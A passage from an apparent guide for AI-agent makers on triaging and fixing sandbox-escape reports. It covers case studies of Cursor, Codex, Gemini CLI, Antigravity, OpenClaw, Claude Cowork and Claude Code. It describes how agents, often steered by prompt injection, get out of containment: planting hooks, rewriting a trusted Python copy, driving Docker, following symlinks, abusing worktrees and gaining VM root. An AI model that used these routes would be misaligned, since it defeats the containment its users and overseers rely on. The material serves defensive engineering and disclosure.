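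HackerOne defines good-faith research as testing done solely to find or fix a flaw, with care to avoid harm, and with results used mainly to make such systems safer. The maker shouldn't decide alone whether a test met that standard, and it can't withdraw its promise of protection afterwards because it dislikes the findings. The promise doesn't widen the programme's scope.

A safe harbour promise also binds only the company that made it. If an agent escapes onto someone else's server, the server's owner has made no such promise. Companies that adopt the AI safe harbour agree to support researchers whom third parties pursue over authorised work, but this doesn't give the researchers immunity. Testers can avoid the problem by directing the escape at a canary server of their own. This also satisfies Anthropic's terms, which allow only the minimum needed to show that a flaw exists.

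### The first day

The order of work matters, because some steps can destroy what a later one needs.

1. Acknowledge the report. CERT/CC describes 24 to 48 hours as common. The reply should come from a named person and give the date of the next message. It shouldn't yet say how serious the flaw is or whether it qualifies for a bounty.
2. Protect the evidence. Someone should save the logs from the harness, the sandbox and the proxy before they expire, and keep a copy of the exact build, which a hosted service may replace the same afternoon. Few people should have access to the report, since it amounts to instructions for an attack. Staff should also keep it away from any AI agent that has access to internal systems, because the attached trace may contain a working prompt injection.
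3. Check for live harm. The saved logs may show the same pattern in other customers' sessions. If they do, or if the reporter is an injured party, the maker should revoke exposed credentials and warn the people affected without waiting for a clean reproduction.
4. Apply a stopgap, such as turning off a feature or removing a destination from the allowlist. The maker hasn't confirmed the report yet, so the stopgap should be easy to reverse. How much disruption it justifies depends on what the logs showed.
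5. Look for duplicates. An earlier report of the same flaw may include a diagnosis that saves days of work. A duplicate also makes the fix more urgent.

The one exception to this order is when data is still leaving. In that case, the maker should cut the connection first and accept losing some evidence.

Checking for duplicates comes last because a busy team is tempted to do it first. A team that closes a report as a duplicate in the first hour may miss that the second reporter's trace shows real damage, or that the failure can still be reproduced after the fix for the first report. The team may also end up arguing publicly with the reporter, as happened with Claude Code.

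### When AI writes the reports

This routine assumes that someone has time to read each report. Maintainers can run out of that time, as Daniel Stenberg has documented at curl, the project he leads, whose data transfer tool runs on billions of devices. In 2025 the project began receiving detailed reports, generated by language models, of flaws that didn't exist. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), a Russian news item. The project ended its bounty at the start of February 2026.

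Then the quality of reports recovered while the volume kept growing. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15–16% of reports were real vulnerabilities again by April, and that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. In May the project was getting more than one report a day, according to Stenberg's figures, quoted by Willison (2026) in *The pressure*. The maintainers closed the intake for all of July to rest and reopened it on 3 August.

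Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), estimate hours to days of work per report, while the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw. Several people often run the same tools and submit the same finding. In an example the slides quote from Contrast Security, a software security company, an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Half an hour of an engineer's time on each would have cost $128,000.

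The mix of valid and invalid reports differs elsewhere. Submissions to one bounty company rose 76% in the year to March 2026 while the valid share stayed at 25%, according to the Financial Times' *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* (2026). In October, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google had stopped accepting reports of product flaws in that program after a surge of invalid AI-written ones.

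Rejecting every report that AI helped to write would be a mistake. The researcher who found the Terrarium flaw used AI, and at curl's rate of confirmation, 30 such reports would include four or five real vulnerabilities. Sandbox makers can sort reports more easily than curl's maintainers can, by handling those with canary evidence first.

Reports of ongoing harm can't wait, however. A volunteer project can choose to take July off, though Stenberg admitted that attackers probably wouldn't. But a company whose customers run agents every night needs a separate address for people who have been harmed, with someone on duty to read it, even when its bug bounty is closed.

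## Finding the assumption that failed and judging the report

Reproducing a failure shows the maker that code crossed the boundary, but not why. The maker needs to know the cause to decide what to fix and to judge the report. If it misreads the cause, it may conclude in good faith that the flaw is someone else's.

### Tracing a failure to its first false assumption

Every component of an agent product relies on assumptions about the others. To find the cause of a failure, an engineer can write down, for each step in the trace, which component acted, what had to be true for that action to be safe, and whether it was true. The first assumption that was false is usually the cause.

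For example, in the report on the invented ExampleBox, an agent could still edit a file in `notes` after the user removed that folder from the writable list and resumed a paused session.

| Step | Component | What it relied on | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user takes `notes` off the list | Settings | The settings file now holds the shorter list | Yes |
| The session resumes | Harness | The list saved with the paused session is still current | No |
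| The sandbox starts again | Sandbox mechanism | The harness has passed on the user's current list | No |
| The agent requests the edit | Model | The user wants this file changed | Yes |
| The edit reaches the disk | Host's kernel | The sandbox has already refused anything forbidden | No |

Three entries are false, but the last two are false only because the harness used an old list. The reporter's ten new sessions support the first row, because they read the same settings file and blocked the edit. To confirm the diagnosis, the engineer makes the harness reload the list when a session resumes, changes nothing else, and replays the trace. If the edit still succeeds, there is a second cause.

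Prompt injection complicates this method. The earliest false assumption in such a trace is usually the model's belief that some text in a README came from the user. An engineer who stops there will try to make the model harder to fool, although the sandbox is supposed to hold even when the model has been fooled. The search should therefore start after everything the containment claim assumes the attacker can already do. A kernel flaw inside a microVM can be the cause of a breach if the claim assumes an attacker with an ordinary user account, but not if it assumes one with full control of the microVM.

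### Which part was at fault

The fault may be in the model, the harness, the sandbox mechanism, the settings or another program on the host. An engineer can usually tell which by changing one at a time.

Replaying the recorded tool calls tests the system without the model. If the calls still cross the boundary, the maker has a containment flaw regardless of the model's reasoning. The engineer can then take out the harness by running the same command directly in the sandbox with the user's settings. If the sandbox now blocks the command, the harness either passed on the wrong settings or ran the command outside the sandbox. If the command still gets through, running it on a fresh installation with default settings shows whether the user's configuration matters. Finally, the engineer can close the host's other programs one by one. If the failure stops when a background service isn't running,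 that service was probably carrying out the action for the agent.

Harness faults are easy to mistake for model faults. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes one in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and control through messaging apps. One OpenClaw agent can send a message into another agent's session. OpenClaw stored these messages with the same label as text typed by the user, so the receiving model treated them as the user's instructions. Anyone watching a rerun would have seen the model obey another agent, but the harness had removed the only clue to where the message came from.

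In other cases a service outside the sandbox trusts its caller too much. Armadin, a security company, reported such a flaw in Claude Cowork, though Anthropic disputed the report. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the service that ran Cowork's commands let the calling program override the network allowlist and relied on each caller to stay within its own session.

A test can also pass when the assumption behind it is false. OpenClaw's developers had a test confirming that the assistant accepted messages from people whose Telegram usernames were on a permitted list. It passed because matching by username worked, but a Telegram user can give up a username, and anyone who then claims it also gets the permission. When the developers fixed the flaw, they kept the test and reversed its expected result. An engineer looking for the cause of a failure should therefore read the tests to see what the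 designers assumed was safe.

### Seven escapes with the host's help

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports seven findings in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. All three researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells software for monitoring agents. In almost every case, the agent could get around the sandbox without breaking it, by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe.

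They distinguish three layers of a sandbox's boundary: what the agent can run, what it can write, and what programs on the host later do with the files it wrote. Many files in a project folder determine what other programs run, so an agent confined to that folder can still affect the rest of the computer. Designers tend to assume it can't, which makes the third layer easy to overlook.

| Product | Assumption that failed | Vendor's response |
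|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | A list of forbidden operations covers every dangerous one in macOS | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Limiting the agent's process also limits what Docker does at its request | Three different verdicts |
| Cursor | The copy of Python in a project folder is safe to run | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git's own files are always in a folder with the usual name | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
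| Codex | A Git command with a harmless name does nothing harmful | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a high-severity bounty |
| Cursor | The hooks configured in a project folder are safe to run | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The list of protected settings files includes every file that can start a program | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |

In the Python finding, the agent escaped without breaking any of the sandbox's rules. Cursor's sandbox let the agent change files in the project, including the project's copy of Python. Cursor's Python extension, which runs outside the sandbox, then ran that copy while checking which versions of Python were available. The first false assumption was in the extension, whose developers had no reason to expect a sandboxed program to rewrite Python.

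Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four failure modes. Lists of forbidden operations can't cover everything a complex operating system allows. Project settings are often executable code. Lists of safe commands check the command's name but not its arguments. Privileged background services run outside the sandbox. Four of the seven findings involve project settings or other project files that the host runs.

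The modes overlap, though, and the choice between them affects the repair. Lisichkin (2026, *A time bomb in .vscode*) describes the second Antigravity finding both as an incomplete list and as a case of the editor trusting a file that the agent wrote. A maker who accepts only the first description will add the missing file to the list, but Lisichkin expects the next unlisted file to cause the same failure.

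Pillar's series has two limits as evidence. It doesn't include a count of unsuccessful attempts, so its seven findings can't show how often such flaws occur. Lisichkin's demonstrations of the Docker and Antigravity flaws also gave the agent direct instructions. He argues that instructions hidden in a README or a code comment would work too, but gives no success rate. The missing rate matters for judging how urgent a flaw is, but not for a containment claim that assumes hostile code.

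### Two larger studies of OpenClaw

Seven findings from one company may mostly reflect what that company looks for. Suwansathit and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 470 security advisories for OpenClaw, filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories by the part of the program that contained the flaw, then read the code changes behind representative ones to find the cause.

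Just over half of the advisories concerned either OpenClaw's gateway, which passes messages between its other parts (121), or its connections to messaging platforms (119). The filter that decides which commands may run accounted for 77, and the container boundary for 39. Only 11, or 2.3%, concerned the text that the model reads, so nearly all the repairs were needed outside the model. Prompt injection is not necessarily rare, though, since an attacker may need it to reach a flaw in another part.

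Two of Pillar's patterns also appear in OpenClaw, an unrelated program. In February, its maintainers patched three ways around the command filter within three days, treating them as separate bugs. All three exploited the same false assumption, that a filter can tell what a command will do from its text. Codex's allowlist had a similar flaw with Git. OpenClaw also passed container settings straight to Docker, assuming that only the operator could have written them. An attacker who could influence those settings could have given the agent control of Docker and, through it, the host.

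The causes are less certain than the totals. The study's detailed analysis covers 35 advisories for messaging platforms and 40 for the gateway. Those counts come from a February snapshot of 190 advisories, so the analysis is less informative about what caused the later 280. Advisory counts also depend on where people look, and the first 73 came from a single coordinated audit.

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) is based on reports from users and developers. The researchers collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related. Two language models narrowed the posts to 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers kept 162 posts and 180 issues. Two annotators independently matched each report to weakness types from CWE, a public catalogue of software flaws, and a third settled disagreements.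 The first two agreed exactly on 95% of the posts and 97% of the issues.

Of the 521 labels they assigned, 35% were for access control failures, such as an agent acting beyond its permissions. Another 18% were for exposure of sensitive data, 17% for injection, and 12% for unsafe plugins and other untrusted code.

A label means that a report contains evidence of a weakness, but Akhond and colleagues didn't check whether anyone could exploit it. Reddit posts also count for more in the label counts, because they averaged two labels each while GitHub issues averaged about one. The filter may have missed many relevant posts. The researchers read 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant, but by the 3/*n* rule that only puts the miss rate below about 1.5%. With roughly 24,000 rejected posts, some 350 relevant ones could still be missing, more than twice as many as the study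 kept.

The two studies seem to disagree about how common injection is, as it makes up 17% of labels in one and 2.3% of advisories in the other. Much of the difference probably arises because Akhond and colleagues count ordinary failures to check input as injection, and because Reddit users often write about attacks they fear. In both studies, OpenClaw's mistakes about who may give the agent orders and what it may then access far outnumber escapes from the container. An engineer with a new trace should therefore probably check assumptions about those permissions before suspecting the kernel.

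### Google's two downgrades

Vendors judging a report often confuse whether the containment claim is false with how urgently the flaw needs fixing. Google kept the two questions fairly separate in its decisions on Antigravity. In the decisions quoted by Cohen and colleagues, Google put both findings under "Other valid security vulnerabilities", praised the quality of the reports, and then applied a downgrade because the flaws were difficult to exploit. For the first finding, it specified that the attacker needed "social engineering or trusting a repository with indirect prompt injection".

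There is a good argument for this. A developer who trusts a malicious project has often already given its author a way to run code, because building or testing the project runs the author's scripts. A hole in the agent's sandbox then adds little to the danger. The attacks also had other requirements, according to *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (Lisichkin, 2026). The first worked only if Secure Mode, which is on by default, was switched off and the agent was set to run commands without asking. The second did nothing until the user restarted the editor and reopened the project.

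Lisichkin replies that people choose automatic running because they are tired of clicking "approve", and turn on the sandbox to make it safe. The people who rely on the sandbox most are therefore the most exposed. He adds that any document the agent reads during ordinary work can contain hidden instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to own the repository. A request to restart an editor also hardly looks suspicious.

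An engineer can test the argument about trusted repositories by opening the same project without the agent, marking it as trusted and doing the usual work. If the harm occurs anyway, the sandbox wasn't protecting the user from it. In the second Antigravity attack, the dangerous settings don't exist until the agent writes them, so the user's earlier trust in the repository doesn't explain the harm. Google's downgrade seems reasonable for the first finding but is harder to defend for the second, which got past Secure Mode and needed only a successful injection and a restart. In both cases the sandbox failed to confine the agent, however difficult the attack was.

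Google may also have done more than the press reported. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google hadn't patched either finding. But in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, someone replied to a user that Antigravity 2.1.1 asks for confirmation before the agent touches the editor's settings folder in strict mode. Google released that version on 22 June, four weeks before Pillar's series appeared. The reply doesn't mention Pillar, so the change may have had another cause.

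A vendor can also argue that it never promised the boundary that failed. According to Willison, Google's page for bug hunters already listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity as known issues, ineligible for a reward, in November 2025. Google's AI bounty programme excludes prompt injection on its own, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. That rule is sensible for reports that show only a model following injected instructions, but it's a poor reason to dismiss a report in which the model then gets out of a sandbox.

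### One Docker finding, three verdicts

Published accounts of Pillar's Docker finding contradict each other. Docker Desktop runs containers on a developer's Mac and has broad access to the user's files. The Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI sandboxes limited what the agent's own process could do but still let it use Docker to act on its behalf. The summary table by Cohen and colleagues marks the issue as fixed for all three together, and Techzine also reported it as resolved.

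*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026), the detailed account, describes three different outcomes. Cursor rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it. OpenAI paid for the report but marked it as informational and declined to issue a CVE number. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk, so it didn't consider this a bug. The advisory linked in the summary table is Cursor's own, so the detailed account is the one to follow, and only Cursor is known to have shipped a fix.

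OpenAI's verdict is the most interesting because the company agreed that the behaviour was unintended. It said the flaw depended on configuration, because in its current permissions model the agent can't reach local services such as Docker unless the active profile explicitly allows them. Lisichkin had switched on network access, which is off by default, so his trace doesn't contradict a claim about default settings.

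But OpenAI also states that Codex confines writes to the workspace. Someone who turns on network access to install a package has no reason to expect that limit to disappear. On macOS, a connection to a local service counts as a network operation, so one setting gave Codex access to both the internet and Docker. The false assumption was that "network access" meant only access to the internet. So "informational" is too mild a rating for the version Lisichkin tested. The permissions model that OpenAI describes may have fixed the problem, but Lisichkin doesn't report a retest.

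The Gemini CLI team's answer has the same weakness as Vercel's open-by-default network. Users who never read the documentation will expect more of the sandbox than it provides.

### SharedRoot and the label "Informative"

Anthropic made an unusually clear claim about Claude Cowork. When Cowork runs on a user's computer, the agent's code runs in a virtual machine that has access to the folder the user selected and one settings folder. Anthropic wrote that "nothing else on the host is visible", and that the design should hold even if Claude behaves in a misaligned way.

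On 23 July 2026 researchers at Accomplish AI described an attack they called SharedRoot, which used a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel to gain root inside the machine. From there, according to the security company SOCRadar, they could reach a writable connection to the Mac's file system and work with files available to the logged-in user. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* pointed out that those files could include SSH keys and cloud credentials. Anthropic classified the report as "Informative", a label bounty programmes use for reports that contain useful information but don't call for an immediate fix.

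There is a reasonable case for the label. The attack needs Cowork's local mode, a vulnerable kernel and several reachable system functions. The kernel flaw was in Linux, which Anthropic doesn't maintain. Accomplish AI tested the attack on its own Mac, and SOCRadar found no confirmed use of it against anyone else. Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, which TechRadar treats as a partial mitigation.

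Even so, the claim that nothing else on the host is visible still fails. Anthropic had designed the virtual machine to contain a hostile Claude, so the claim covered an attacker inside it. Anthropic had also explained that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive an attacker with root in the virtual machine, because the other four depended on the machine's own kernel. SharedRoot suggests that the limit on visible files was one of those four. If so, the first false assumption was that code in the virtual machine would never gain root, and it hardly matters whose kernel flaw allowed it to.

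"Informative" may fairly describe the report's urgency, at least for customers whose sessions have moved to the cloud. But the report showed that the containment claim was false for local mode as Accomplish AI tested it.

### What a severity score leaves out

Vendors and reporters often rate a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score combines the damage a flaw allows with how an attacker reaches it, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether anyone besides the attacker has to act. These questions are hard to answer when the attacker gets in through text that an agent reads.

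If hidden text in a README leads an agent to break out of its sandbox and take over the developer's account, two analysts could agree completely about the damage and still score the attack differently under version 3.1 of CVSS. One treats the README as a file that somebody opened on the computer, so she marks the attack as local and dependent on a user's action. She also marks it as complex, because the model might not follow the hidden instructions, and gets 7.7. The other points out that the attacker published the text on the internet and that the agent fetched it with nobody watching. He marks the attack as remote and simple, with no user action needed, and gets 10.0.

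The complexity setting is especially crude, because it has only two values. An injection that works once in a thousand attempts can get the same score reduction as one that works nearly every time, like the pasted prompt in Anthropic's internal exercise. The score also doesn't reflect how many tries the attacker gets. If 50,000 agent sessions read a poisoned package description and 0.1% of them obey it, the attacker controls about 50 machines.

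The question about user action causes a different problem. Analysts lower the score when an attack needs somebody to act, since that person can refuse. In CVSS 3.1, this cuts the part of the score that measures ease of attack by 27%. Yet Claude Code's users approved the great majority of permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so this doesn't show how often users would approve a malicious one, but it gives little reason to treat the need for approval as a strong defence. CVSS 4.0 at least distinguishes users who knowingly take part in an attack's steps from users who are just doing their work.

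Vendors sometimes lower their own ratings because an attack needs unusual settings. A CVSS 3.1 base score shouldn't drop for that reason, because analysts are supposed to assume the product is in the vulnerable configuration. Google's downgrade followed its own reward rules, so it didn't break the CVSS rule. But readers who compare the two kinds of rating may think the parties disagree about the damage when they differ only on whether the settings affect the rating.

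Scores for single flaws can also understate what an attacker gains by combining them. The kernel flaw in SharedRoot scored 7.8, according to TechRadar. That is the usual score for a Linux flaw that turns an ordinary user into root, and it covers damage within one Linux system but not to the Mac's files. The score rises to 8.8 if an analyst marks the same kind of flaw as also harming a system beyond the one that contains it.

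Suwansathit and colleagues found a similar gap in OpenClaw. Three advisories, each rated moderate or high, described flaws that together formed a complete route from a model's tool call to running commands on the host. The first two flaws let an agent direct OpenClaw's gateway connection to an attacker's server, which exposed a login token. The third let anyone with the token rewrite the list of approved commands. The assumption behind each flaw was reasonable as long as no attacker could use the other flaws. A maker that repairs flaws only in order of their individual scores could leave such a route open for weeks, so it should also score the whole route and give that score to whoever schedules repairs.

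## Choosing the design change

Once engineers know which assumption failed, they have to decide how much of the product to change. In the ExampleBox report, the harness restored an old list of writable folders when a session resumed. The maker could make that one function reload the list, a point fix that would stop the reported trace. A class fix would stop every trace that relies on the same assumption, for example by never saving permissions with a session. The maker could also have the sandbox mechanism read the user's settings directly, so that a mistake in the harness no longer matters, or it could remove the pause function. Moving everything into a microVM would take the most work and would not fix this failure, since the harness would give the microVM the same old list.

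### What each response costs

| Response | Cost in usability | Cost in running speed | Delay (rough estimate) | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point fix | Little or none | None | Days to weeks | Attackers are using the flaw, or a larger repair will take time |
| Class fix | Some ordinary work may break | Usually small | Weeks | Other parts of the product rely on the same assumption |
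| Moving enforcement outside the agent's control | Projects can no longer set their own exceptions | A small cost per check | Weeks to months | The agent's code can edit or avoid whatever enforces the rule |
| Removing the capability | Total, for people who used it | None | Hours, if an off switch exists | Few people need it, or nobody knows how to make it safe |
| Replacing the isolation layer | New setup, more disk space, harder file sharing | Slight to severe, depending on the work | Months | The layer itself failed, or the claim assumes a stronger attacker than the layer can stop |

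A point fix is a sensible first step, but the maker shouldn't close the report after shipping one. OpenClaw, for example, patched one command filter three separate times. A class fix takes longer because someone has to search for the other places where the same assumption occurs.

The third response is needed when an agent can change its own limits. Claude Code reads some settings from the project folder, where the agent can write. Anthropic therefore doesn't let a project's settings switch off filesystem isolation. Only the user's own settings, an administrator's settings or a command-line option can do that. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could also override a user's ban on retrying blocked commands outside the sandbox. The drawback is that a team can't put such an exception in its shared repository, so each developer or an administrator has to set it.

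Some evidence suggests that outside enforcement works. Rashidi cites Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a fixed policy before the call runs. Under a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%. That result depends on nobody compromising the checking program. Rashidi also points out that all the enforcement systems in the survey rely on an honest policy author and do not address mistakes in the policy.

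Removing a capability can be quick if the maker has already built a switch for it. Claude Code normally lets the agent ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, but a strict mode removes that option. In strict mode, tools that can't run in the sandbox fail unless the user lists them as exceptions.

Replacing the isolation layer requires the most work from users. Anthropic rates the setup effort minimal to low for its built-in command sandbox, medium for a ready-made development container and high for a virtual machine. In Docker's product, every sandbox also keeps its own copy of the virtual machine and the container images. According to Rashidi, researchers almost never compare isolation layers with permission systems on a shared benchmark. A maker deciding whether to pay for a stronger layer or better permissions therefore has little data.

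### A settings file that did not exist yet

In January 2026, researchers reported that code in Claude Code's sandbox could leave behind commands that would run outside the sandbox the next time the user started the program. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), the sandbox on Linux failed to protect a project's `settings.json` file if the file didn't exist at startup. That file can contain hooks, so anyone who can write to it can choose commands that Claude Code will run with the user's full permissions.

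Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, traced the flaw to a single check that Claude Code made when the sandbox started. If the settings file existed, Claude Code made it read-only. If it didn't, Claude Code protected nothing, and the folder where the file belonged stayed writable. The designers had assumed that any settings file that needed protection would already exist. Most projects don't have the file, because Claude Code creates it only when somebody configures settings for that project, so they were vulnerable by default.

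The three researchers, who work for the security company Cymulate, reported the flaw on 5 January. Anthropic assessed the report the next day, and 16 days after receiving it shipped a fix in version 2.1.2. GitLab's entry gives the fixed version but doesn't describe the change. Kalendarov and colleagues had several suggestions, which differ in how much they would protect:

| Rule | What could still get through | Basis |
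|---|---|---|
| Protect `settings.json` even when it is missing | Changes to other files in the same folder | Documented: the reporters recommended it |
| Make the agent's settings folder read-only, except for subfolders known to be safe | Changes to files that other programs obey | Documented: the reporters recommended it |
| Reject agent settings that were new or changed during a sandboxed session | Changes to files that other programs obey | Documented: the reporters recommended it |
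| Protect a fixed list of files that shells, Git and code editors obey | Changes to files missing from the list | Documented: Anthropic's sandbox library has such a list |
| Protect every file that a program on the host obeys without asking the user | Harmful code that the user decides to run | Illustration |

The symptom, the cause and the first four rules are documented. The last rule is an illustration of how far a class fix could go. In full, it might read:

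> Code in the sandbox may not create, change, rename, replace or delete any file that a program outside the sandbox will run, load as settings or treat as trusted without asking the user. This applies whether or not the file exists when the session starts.

The words "without asking the user" are necessary because a coding agent's job is to write programs that people then run. A rule against changing anything the host might run would stop the agent from editing the project at all. With those words included, the agent can still write a test that the developer later decides to run, but it can't replace the copy of Python that an editor runs unprompted, as in Pillar's finding about Cursor. The test may still do harm, so the safest place to run it is inside the sandbox.

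A maker could start applying this rule by logging which files the agent, the editor, Git and the terminal open when a developer starts them in a project. The log would give a better list than guessing, though it would miss files opened only by programs that nobody ran during the logging.

### Why protecting a missing file broke Git

Even the narrowest rule in the table was awkward to implement on Linux. Claude Code's sandbox uses an open-source library called sandbox-runtime, which uses bubblewrap. In *Preserve ENOENT for missing mandatory deny paths*, a proposed change to that library, n01e0 (2026) explains that bubblewrap's mounts alone can't specify that a file is missing and must stay missing. The library worked around this by putting a stand-in at each protected path, which stopped code in the sandbox from creating a real file there.

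But Git also ran in the sandbox, and it found strange objects in the project folder where there would normally be nothing. One user reported that Git listed them all as new files and failed to add the developer's work. The stand-ins covered settings for shells, Git and editors, so an ordinary project could contain many of them.

The proposal, from April 2026, would drop the stand-ins for missing files on the library's built-in list but keep them for paths that users explicitly protect. The same user confirmed that this made Git work again. However, the change would also bring back the false assumption behind CVE-2026-25725 for everything on the built-in list, unless some other check protects those files. n01e0 correctly notes that the change matches a limit the library already documents, but a reviewer who saw only the Git problem could easily approve it without noticing the security risk.

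Another illustrative approach is to let the agent work on a copy of the project. When the session ends, a program outside the sandbox compares the copy with the original and holds back any new or changed file that the host would act on. The comparison detects such a file even if it did not exist when the session began. Rashidi describes a research design, YoloFS, that also stages an agent's changes before they take effect. This approach adds a step to the end of every session. Because users approve nearly every prompt, the program should ask only about the held-back files and accept ordinary edits automatically.

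### Three flaws between components

In CVE-2026-25725, the sandbox let a file through, and another program later acted on it. Three other flaws also involved code outside the sandbox, though each broke a different assumption.

The simplest case involves symbolic links, which are files that redirect a program to another location. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), a command in Claude Code's sandbox couldn't write outside the workspace, but it could create a link that pointed there. Claude Code itself ran outside the sandbox and wouldn't normally write outside the workspace without asking. But when it wrote to a path through such a link, it followed the link and changed a file elsewhere. The false assumption was that a path that begins in the workspace also ends there. Each component was safe alone, so separate tests of the two could both have passed.

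Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.64. There were at least three ways to do it. Banning links that lead out of the workspace would break some build tools, which normally create them. Claude Code could instead check where a path really leads before writing, but hostile code might change the link between the check and the write. Running the file-writing part of Claude Code under the same limits as its commands would avoid both problems, because the kernel would refuse the write wherever the link pointed.

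The second flaw involved Git worktrees, which are extra working copies of a repository. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), Claude Code let a worktree take a name that Git reserves for its own data, and let the agent move to worktrees outside the sandboxed project. This broke the assumption that a folder's name and position reliably show what it contains. An attacker who got a user to run Claude Code on a malicious repository could overwrite files in the user's home folder and run code outside the sandbox.

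A point fix would reject the reserved name, while a class fix would check the real location and origin of every folder before any part of Claude Code treated it as Git's own. This flaw affected versions from 2.1.38 until the fix in 2.1.163, so it was already present when Anthropic fixed the link flaw in 2.1.64. Both flaws relied partly on links that led somewhere unexpected. A single check on every path that Claude Code opens might have stopped both, but the two advisories don't give enough detail to be sure.

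The third flaw was in Google's Antigravity and is separate from the two findings that Google downgraded. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, showed that Antigravity's built-in tool for finding files by name passed the agent's search text unchecked to a search program, which could treat the text as an instruction to run code. Secure Mode, the strictest setting, didn't prevent this because its restrictions applied to shell commands, and the built-in search ran before those checks.

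Lisichkin identifies two immediate causes: the tool accepted any text, and it didn't mark where the search program's options ended. Correcting either would be a point fix. The more general mistake was assuming that a tool with a limited purpose needs no sandbox. Press accounts date the report to 6 January 2026, while Lisichkin's timeline gives 7 January. Google marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February, more than seven weeks later. Lisichkin doesn't describe what Google changed, but argues that makers should isolate tools instead of depending on input checks.

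### Testing the usual design rules

Security engineers often recommend four rules for agent sandboxes. Applied to these four flaws, they give uneven protection:

| Rule | Settings file | Symbolic link | Worktree | Antigravity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny by default | Yes, if it covers the settings folder | No | Partly | Yes, if the tool accepts only plain search text |
| One policy for the agent and its helpers | Yes, if every later session is also confined | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the policy forbids what the injected command does |
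| Judge the whole command | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep network checks and credentials outside | No | No | No | No |

**Deny by default** means listing what is permitted and refusing the rest. Rashidi cites a study that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A list of forbidden things fails if it leaves out even one that matters, as happened with `settings.json`. An empty list of permitted things must refuse everything. Anthropic's sandbox library once left the network open when a policy named no permitted domains, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*.

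This rule's main drawback is that it breaks tools. Apache Magpie, an open-source project, keeps a catalogue of errors that a strict sandbox causes, including lost access to the programs and hardware keys that developers use to log in to other machines. Each entry gives the setting to loosen and the reason for it. Recording this is good practice because an engineer should check the loosened settings first when a failure report arrives. However, the rule doesn't address the symbolic link problem, because the sandbox already refused writes outside the workspace and the program that followed the link wasn't subject to the sandbox.

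**One policy for the agent and its helpers** would have helped with all four flaws, so it's probably the most valuable rule. Claude Code doesn't follow it by default. For example, its list of permitted domains doesn't limit the built-in tool that fetches web pages. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the most common mistake is believing that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. Users can run the whole Claude Code process inside sandbox-runtime, a setup that Anthropic rates as low effort.

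That brings the file tools, hooks and helper programs under the same limits. But it puts Claude Code's own login inside the boundary with the hostile code, unless a relay outside the boundary adds the login to each request. It also protects against the settings-file flaw only if the user starts every later session the same way, because a single unconfined start would run the planted hooks with full permissions.

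**Judging the whole command** addresses a narrower mistake. The Antigravity tool was harmless by name, and only its input made it dangerous. OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Claude Code, whose check misjudged commands that pass their output to one another and let forbidden file writes through. Claude Code now checks the entire line before letting a command run outside the sandbox. Every command in a chain must match one of the user's exceptions, and a line that redirects output to a file runs inside it.

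Even reading the whole command line can't show what a script will do. Anthropic warns that if an exception covers a script in the project folder, Claude can rewrite the script and then run it outside the sandbox. Checks on command text are useful for deciding when to ask the user, but a maker shouldn't base a containment claim on them.

**Keeping network checks and credentials outside the sandbox** limits what code can do before it escapes. It would not have prevented any of the four flaws, because in each case the hostile code ran as the user, outside the proxy and able to reach the user's files. Kalendarov and colleagues found that the container for Google's Gemini CLI included the folder with the user's Google login token. Hostile code could steal the token without escaping and use it from another computer until the user revoked it. The researchers told Google on 7 January and published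 90 days later, when there was still no fix. A relay outside the container could have held the token and added it to permitted requests. Code inside could still have misused those requests during the session, but it couldn't have taken the token.

### What 948 kernel flaws mean for containers

None of these flaws was a failure of the isolation layer, so replacing it comes last in the order of responses. But a maker also has to consider how long the layer will remain secure, and one recent experiment gives less reason for confidence in containers.

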